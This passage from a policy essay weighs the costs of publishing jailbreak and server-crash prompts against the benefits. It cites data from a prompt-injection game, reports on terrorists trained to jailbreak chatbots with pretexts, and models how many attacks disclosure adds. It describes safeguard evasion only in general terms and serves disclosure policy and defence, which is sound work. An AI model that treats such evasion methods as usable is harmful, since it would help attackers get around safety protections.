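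Players were also selective about which attacks they reused. Some attacks failed only because the model's reply continued past the opening words that signal success, and players reused these about as rarely as other failed attacks. They were looking for texts that had demonstrably worked, and someone who publishes a jailbreak they found normally tells readers that it worked.

The copied texts often worked again. In 23.2% of the successful attacks where the model granted access directly, the attacker had received the text before first using it. Some of those attackers might have learned the text another way, such as by talking to other players outside the game.

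Most of the reuse came from players who were already attacking others. This suggests that a published prompt mainly gives existing attackers another tool and turns few harmless people into attackers. But the game allowed and rewarded attacks, so it can't show how many people would copy an attack if doing so were a crime. Its players were also reading attacks that had just cost them money, so they probably read them more closely than they would a stranger's post. In 78% of the attacks on other players, the defending model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is old and fairly weak.

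Chen and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that security tools could describe an attack's technique without showing its full text. The game always showed the full text, so its records contain no data on how much reuse a description alone would produce.

### What Boko Haram's former members described

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support their call for better disclosure by citing a study which reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the study on 10 July 2026. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria.

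The former members said that both main factions used chatbots to repair weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and review them afterwards. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, taught selected commanders in person. The trainers supplied laptops and explained how to prompt and jailbreak the models. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Both factions then created special units to query the models, and lower-ranking fighters generally had to send their questions to these units.

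This is serious evidence that people who intend violence can get past safeguards, but it doesn't show that they copied published prompts. The commanders learned from trainers, who may have learned from prompts online, but HSToday doesn't report where the trainers got their methods. The organisation it describes had teachers, paid subscriptions and someone to ask when a model refused, which makes it very different from a lone, unskilled person pasting in a prompt.

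ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* notes that most of the use Juelich describes dates from 2024, and that one commander said a simple pretext could get around the restrictions. A group that could do this did not need a published universal jailbreak. AI companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since then. If they have, simple pretexts will fail more often, and a published prompt that still works would be more useful to such a group than it was in 2024.

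It is less clear whether the group could have done the same harm without AI. HSToday says the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS quotes a stronger claim, that several improvements together enabled operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". Even that claim doesn't show how much jailbreaks contributed, because some of the help, such as advice on vehicle repair and logistics, would not have triggered a safeguard. The evidence also comes from former members' memories, and nobody can compare the group's attacks with the ones it would have planned without a chatbot.

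Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. They don't say whether those jailbreaks were already public, so the example doesn't show that the criminals copied published prompts.

### What attackers could have used instead

If an attacker would soon have found the prompt anyway, publishing it only brings the attack forward. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held software flaws each year. At a constant rate, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo would be

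1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365) ≈ 1.4%

On that figure, almost every embargo on a software flaw would end with the secret intact.

Different people finding the same flaw independently has probably become more common. In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to use it before the embargo ended. One case doesn't establish a rate, but many more people are now looking for flaws. Public flaw records list 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. The maintainers of Linux now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

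People seldom arrive at the same wording for a jailbreak, judging by the 0.03% figure from the Tensor Trust game, but an attacker only needs a prompt that has the same effect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Many people try prompts on these models every day, so somebody will soon find another jailbreak for a model that has that many.

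A rate of 5.7% a year is far too low for such a model. If there is a 50% chance each month that someone finds an equivalent jailbreak, the chance that nobody finds one in three months is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight. For a model that withstands weeks of expert testing, the rate might be much closer to the software figure. A single rediscovery rate for "jailbreaks" would hide this difference.

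Two teams that tested the same model independently could estimate how many jailbreaks it has from the overlap between their lists. If each found 50 and five appeared on both lists, the total would be about 50 × 50 ÷ 5 = 500, and keeping one secret would make little difference. If 40 appeared on both, the total would be only about 63, and keeping one secret would matter more. The method assumes that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find. Since some are easier than others, both teams will tend to find the same ones, and the true total will be higher than the estimate. The teams would also have to agree on when two prompts count as the same jailbreak.

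An attacker may not need a jailbreak. In *Jailbreaking*, a post for the security firm Blue41, Van hamme argues that attackers take the easiest route. They can download an open model whose safeguards someone has already removed, and it will keep answering, whereas a jailbreak of a commercial chatbot may stop working at any time. He also argues that jailbreaks produce little that people can't find through search engines or in textbooks, though he expects jailbreaks to become more dangerous as models improve. He gives no data on what attackers do.

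Open models are weaker than the best closed ones, but they soon catch up. Lbath and colleagues found that, on twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models typically caught up with closed ones after about 8 months. In a comparison by Anthropic, the open-weight GLM 5.3 built complete software attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic first gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. A jailbreak of the most capable model may therefore give attackers an advantage for months rather than years, though they could still do a lot of damage in that time. These figures cover only attacks on software, so they don't show how soon an open model could match a jailbroken one on biological weapons.

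Models answer some dangerous requests without a jailbreak. ASIS reports that when the organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested models with prompts based on real terrorism cases, the models refused only 57% of them. The other answers may still have been useless to a terrorist. But if a model gives the same help to someone who simply asks, a published jailbreak can't be blamed for it.

### Copying a crash prompt

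Someone who copies a crash prompt can use it to disrupt a service but not to get forbidden information, so the likely attackers are people with a grudge, extortionists, rivals and vandals. The damage is lost service and wasted computing time. These people could also flood the service with ordinary traffic, but that usually takes many machines, while some crash prompts work with a single request. Publication could therefore help someone who wants to cause an outage but can't send enough traffic to do it.

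Repeated use of a published prompt is fairly easy to detect. If a server keeps failing just after requests that contain the same odd control symbols, the operator can find the pattern and block it. The first crash will still happen before anyone notices, and it may erase the evidence unless the server saves each request before processing it. Prompts that cause very long answers are harder to recognise because each one can look different, but the accounts that send them use unusually many tokens.

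The vLLM crash prompt is public and should still work on vulnerable installations, but that doesn't show that a stranger has used it to stop a server. To attribute an outage to the publication, an investigator would need the date of the crash, the request that came just before it and the installed version of vLLM. An unexplained restart isn't enough, since ordinary bugs also crash serving programs.

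Honeypots would work well for measuring copycat misuse. Researchers could put a few out-of-date model servers online, with no real users, and record whether anyone sends them the published prompt. If they started before a new crash prompt became public, they could compare attempts before and after publication. This would miss attacks aimed at particular companies, but it would show whether people were using the prompt indiscriminately against any server they could find.

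### Counting too much and too little

A jump in the use of a prompt after publication can be much larger than the misuse that publication adds. The new users are bound to include many who mean no harm, such as researchers testing the prompt, journalists checking it, and people who are just curious. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2,000 accounts send a published jailbreak in its first month. Of these, 50 ask for something dangerous, and the prompt still works for 20. If 15 of those 20 could have got the same help from an open model, publication enabled five people to do something they otherwise couldn't.

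Better detection can also inflate the count. Once a prompt is public, vendors and security firms write filters that recognise it, so detected attempts rise even if people use the prompt no more than before. A vendor that has kept its old logs can correct for this by running the new filter over them.

Other people may also have had the prompt before it became public, because jailbreaks leak and people trade them in private groups. A vendor could roughly estimate how much use publication added by searching its logs for prompts that finders had reported privately, and comparing those later published with those still withheld. If the withheld prompts also turn up in strangers' accounts, people are finding them or passing them around without publication. The vendor could subtract that background use from the use of the published prompts. The two sets would need to be similarly dangerous, because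 finders are probably more willing to publish mild jailbreaks.

The opposite error, missing real misuse, is harder to correct. A successful jailbreak looks like a normal conversation, and the safety classifier that failed to block it may also fail to flag it for review. Attackers can reword a published prompt until a text search no longer finds it, so the most careful copycats are the least likely to be counted. The harm may also occur months later and outside the chat, and investigators who find a fraudulent letter or a bomb have no reason to look for a prompt. When people run a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the vendor can't search their prompts at all, because only they have any record of them.

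## Weighing earlier fixes against added attacks

Publishing a working prompt before a fix exists may bring the fix forward, and it will probably bring more attacks in the meantime. A short calculation shows how much sooner the fix must come to make up for them. It uses four quantities:

- *a*, the daily attacks by people who already have the prompt
- *c*, the daily attacks that publication adds
- *T*, the days to a fix if the prompt stays private
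- *P*, the days to a fix after publication

If every attack does equal harm and attacks stop with the fix, secrecy allows *a* × *T* attacks and publication allows (*a* + *c*) × *P*. Publishing therefore reduces harm only if

(*a* + *c*) × *P* < *a* × *T*

In an invented example, there are *a* = 2 attacks a day under secrecy, publication adds *c* = 8 a day, and the fix takes *T* = 100 days if the prompt is kept secret. Secrecy then allows 200 attacks in total. Publication leads to 10 attacks a day, so it results in fewer attacks only if the fix arrives in under 20 days. If the prompt is already circulating and *a* is 20, secrecy allows 2,000 attacks and publication leads to 28 a day, so the fix only has to arrive in under about 71 days. The same eight extra attacks a day matter less when the prompt has already leaked.

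A vendor's typical speed is a poor guide to *P*, because a few very slow fixes can account for most of the damage. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites research on software flaws that attackers were using before a patch existed. After someone detected the attack, the flaw stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days but a mean of 34. At 10 attacks a day, the median delay would allow 90 attacks, which is below 200, but the mean delay would allow 340.

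### How many attacks publication adds

The PHP flaws of October 2026, known as PHP2Shell, illustrate how suddenly attacks can rise. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, as saying that the company saw thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. If that means 2,000 to 9,000 attempts before and 20,000 to 90,000 after, the hourly rate rose by a factor of 30 to 600. With *T* at 100 days, a vendor would have about three days to produce a fix if attacks rose 30-fold, and about four hours if they rose 600-fold.

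However, these were only attempts, and the patch came out with the announcement. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that the PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful exploitation. News of the flaws had also leaked the day before the announcement, so the "before" figure doesn't show how many attempts there would have been if the flaws had stayed secret.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises an older study of 18 flaws, by Bilge and Dumitras, that found an even larger jump. Attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and their volume then rose by up to 100,000 times. At that extreme, four and a half minutes of attacks after disclosure would equal 312 days of attacks before it. But many disclosed flaws attract no attackers. Mosk found that firms with early access to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures relative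 to Chinese and Russian firms without it, while the number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not change. Because flaws differ this much, a finder can't simply take a value of *c* from the most famous case.

The value of *a* can also change while the vendor works. Suppose nobody else has the prompt until day 60, after which attackers use it 20 times a day until a fix on day 100. Under secrecy, there would be 800 attacks instead of 2,000. If publication on day 0 would lead to 28 attacks a day, the fix would have to arrive in under 29 days, rather than 71, for publication to reduce the total.

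*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes an imaginary case where researchers know that attackers will need at least nine months to find a flaw. If the vendor can fix it within that time, *a* is zero and even a very fast response to publication cannot justify the added attacks. People who find real flaws rarely have such a guarantee. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security firm Calif and researchers at OpenAI found the same exploitable PHP flaw on the same day, 11 August.

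### When no fix will come

If nobody can fix the flaw, publication can help only when warned users reduce the harm per attack to below *a* ÷ (*a* + *c*) of its former level. That threshold is 20% in the first example and about 71% in the second.

A company warned about a prompt injection can offset the added attacks by limiting what its assistant may do. Attacks using a published jailbreak are harder to offset because they mostly harm people outside the company.

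Users may take these precautions without seeing the prompt, so the finder should also compare publishing it with issuing a notice that gives only the flaw's class and effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a notice halves the harm per attack and adds one attack a day to the original two. Daily harm falls from 2 units to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Publishing the prompt might persuade a few more companies to take precautions and cut the harm per attack to 40% of its original level, but with eight added attacks the daily total would be 10 × 0.4 = 4, twice the harm expected if the finder said nothing.

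### A deadline as a threat

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats the fix time as something a disclosure policy can change. A planner acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, chooses how long to protect the vendor from disclosure, and the vendor responds to that choice. The vendor pays for the engineering while its customers bear many of the losses, so it may take longer to release a fix than the public would want. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting best deadline as long enough for the vendor to patch but short enough to make it act.

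Threatening to publish can lead to fewer attacks than publishing immediately. Suppose there is a 45-day deadline, with *a* = 2, *c* = 8 and *T* = 100 as before. A vendor that releases its fix on day 44 to avoid publication limits the total to 88 attacks, with no copycats. Immediate publication would do better only if it led to a fix in less than nine days. But if the vendor misses the deadline and releases its fix on day 60, there are 90 attacks before publication and 150 after it, for a total of 240, compared with 200 if there had been no deadline.

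If those are the only two outcomes, the deadline reduces the expected number of attacks as long as the vendor meets it more than about 26% of the time. Project Zero's vendors met their deadlines far more often, but we shouldn't expect the same from companies that don't answer reports of jailbreaks.

This argument assumes that a fix is possible, that the vendor believes the threat and that rushing doesn't make the patch worse. According to *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), Arora, Telang and Xu extend their model to consider patch quality, users who don't install patches and users who find workarounds.

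Landolt and colleagues list three further conditions for an embargo to protect people: attackers don't already know the flaw, the vendor patches it before others rediscover it, and users update before attackers can turn the patch into an attack. They think AI makes all three less likely to hold. The third matters little for a hosted chatbot, but the first two are doubtful for any model that is easy to jailbreak.

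In the game-theoretic model in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, vendors disclose flaws by releasing updates, and disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws with few resources. That resembles the example with *a* = 20, where publication adds proportionally less because attackers are already busy.

### After the fix

Once a fix exists, publishing the prompt can no longer make the vendor produce it sooner. It can help operators test the update, or frighten them into installing it. But it puts at risk operators who have not updated and users of other vendors' models that still have the flaw. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, in *Network Security Vulnerabilities and Disclosure Policy*, describe the same conflict for ordinary software updates, which protect only the people who install them but help attackers work out the flaw.

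Landolt and colleagues count each attack as less harmful as the share of unpatched systems falls. Suppose 2% of all installations update each day, so that all are patched after 50 days, and publication adds eight attacks a day. Publishing on the day of the fix does as much harm as 200 attacks on a fully unpatched population. Waiting 30 days reduces that to 32, because only 40% of installations are still unpatched by then, and those update over the next 20 days.

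In practice, updating is slower and often incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite measurements of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which half were patched within 27 days with silent updates and 41 days with manual ones. Updating can be much rarer among servers that run language models. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) spent a year scanning the internet for exposed copies of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. For five known flaws, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses with a vulnerable version were upgraded in place. The whole population improved more than those figures suggest, because many addresses disappeared and new ones appeared with other versions. Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to other serving programs such as vLLM.

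Waiting protects only operators who will eventually update. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions without active support. A finder who waits for those systems to be updated will wait for years. Once updates have nearly stopped, further delay mostly keeps the test from operators who want it and leaves the neglected systems as exposed as before.

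Attackers may also learn the flaw from the patch, in which case publishing the prompt helps them less. Lbath and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases, using only what was public on each release date. Attackers may likewise be able to reconstruct a prompt that crashes a server from the code change that fixes the crash. But a jailbreak of a hosted model may stay secret long after it is fixed.

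The first vendor's fix does not protect other vendors' models. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) found that a published jailbreak also worked on a provider's model that the original study had not tested. The finder has to repeat the calculation for each vendor that has not finished its fix, and add up the results.

### Who gains from the knowledge

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing AI research helps people who misuse it more than people who defend against misuse. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2, when both sides of the dispute over the delay were borrowing arguments from software security. Their framework doesn't give a number of attacks, but it helps in estimating *c* and judging whether a fix is likely.

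In its account, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Working attack code widens this zone to include people with very little skill, and a prompt widens it about as far as possible.

Publication helps defenders if they lacked the knowledge, if more people will now look for a solution, if a good solution exists, and if it can spread easily. Shevlane and Dafoe think software usually meets these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch fully removes the flaw and spreads over the internet. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits. They give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. No update can stop people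 from trusting a familiar voice, and it would do harm if they did. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

Jailbreaks fall between the two sides of that comparison, because a fix to a hosted model reaches all users at once but is usually incomplete. The vendor is the defender best able to act and already has the prompt, so publication can only inform other defenders. The case for publishing is therefore weaker than it would be for research that no defender had seen.

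People who find these prompts sometimes argue that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the decision and have researchers ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise, each of ten teams could excuse its own publication by pointing to the other nine. The chance that attackers will find the prompt themselves still matters, because no agreement among researchers can prevent that.

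Arora, Telang and Xu's model starts from what makes a vendor act, so it is more useful to a finder when the vendor is lazy and the flaw is fixable. If the vendor is already working hard on a flaw it can only partly repair, a deadline would add little, and Shevlane and Dafoe's questions about what attackers and defenders each learn matter more.

### Four cases

When a prompt crashes a server and a patch already exists, publishing the prompt gives operators a test they can run on their own machines, while each attack causes an outage that a restart can usually end. A delay is easy to justify because the same operators receive both the benefit and the harm. Waiting a few weeks for the prompt spares operators who update slowly some attacks, with little loss to those who update promptly.

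**Runaway output on a hosted service.** The vendor pays for the wasted computing and hears from customers when the service slows down. It has much less reason to delay a fix than the vendor in Arora, Telang and Xu's model, so publication would probably not make *P* much shorter than *T*. An attacker can find prompts that cause runaway output for cents, so *c* may be small too, except for attacks by vandals who can't run a search themselves. The vendor needs better limits on use, which it can test with prompts it generates itself.

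For a narrow jailbreak, a short *P* can be misleading. Suppose the vendor blocks the published wording on day 3, but variants work until day 100. With *a* = 2 and *c* = 8, there are 30 attacks in the first three days. If half of the copycats and everyone who already had the prompt then reword it, six attacks a day continue for 97 days. The total is 612, compared with 200 under secrecy. The finder should count *P* from publication until the vendor has dealt with the variants.

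**A universal jailbreak that yields help with mass-casualty weapons** would rarely lead to an attack, but one attack could kill thousands. Suppose one malicious person every hundred days would use the private prompt, and publication adds one a day. If *T* is 100, the fix must arrive within about a day. Even a day is too long, because someone who gets usable instructions in the first hour keeps them after the vendor blocks the prompt. A regulator or government can press the vendor without publishing the prompt. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that UK AI Security Institute researchers who worked on a powerful attack of this general kind gave the affected companies at least six weeks' notice and withheld the attack strings and code.

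| Case | What the model favours | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patched server crash | The full prompt, some weeks after the fix | Widespread attacks already under way, which would favour earlier release |
| Runaway output on a hosted service | A notice of the effect and of useful limits | A vendor that denies the problem and sets no limits |
| Narrow jailbreak | A notice, with the prompt private at least until the repair covers variants | Output so mild that misuse hardly matters |
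| Universal jailbreak for mass-casualty weapons | Private reports only | Solid evidence that the prompt no longer gives dangerous help on any current model |

### Costs and benefits outside the count

Attacks rarely do equal harm. People who hold a secret prompt may be skilled and choose valuable targets, while most copycats may be vandals. If each attack by the first group does ten times as much harm, the condition in the original example becomes (20 + 8) × *P* < 20 × 100, and the limit rises from 20 days to about 71. This favours publication when serious criminals already have the prompt. If copycats do more harm per attack, the limit falls.

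Fear of attacks also does harm. The Vanguard USA reports that the British government took 32 services offline after the PHP announcement, largely as a precaution. People who needed those services lost access to them, even if no attacker succeeded. Customers may also stop trusting a vendor that hid a serious flaw, and a vendor may stop cooperating with a finder who published without warning.

The framework also leaves out scientific value. Shevlane and Dafoe do this deliberately, and they warn that the framework should be only one input to a decision about publishing. For a jailbreak that produces rude jokes, the value of letting others repeat an experiment could easily outweigh the misuse. Only an extraordinary experiment would justify publishing a weapons jailbreak, and a few trusted laboratories could repeat that experiment in private.

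Finally, the model assumes that the finder will report the flaw. People look for flaws partly for money and credit, and they respond when the rewards change. Mosk found that when large firms began finding more of their own flaws with Mythos Preview, outside researchers who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. A rule that denied jailbreak finders both payment and publication might likewise send them to other work, or to buyers who ask for silence. But in *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, Thursby and Nizovtsev (2005) show that people who care only about minimising losses, and not about fame, may still choose public disclosure, and that under some conditions society is better off when they do.
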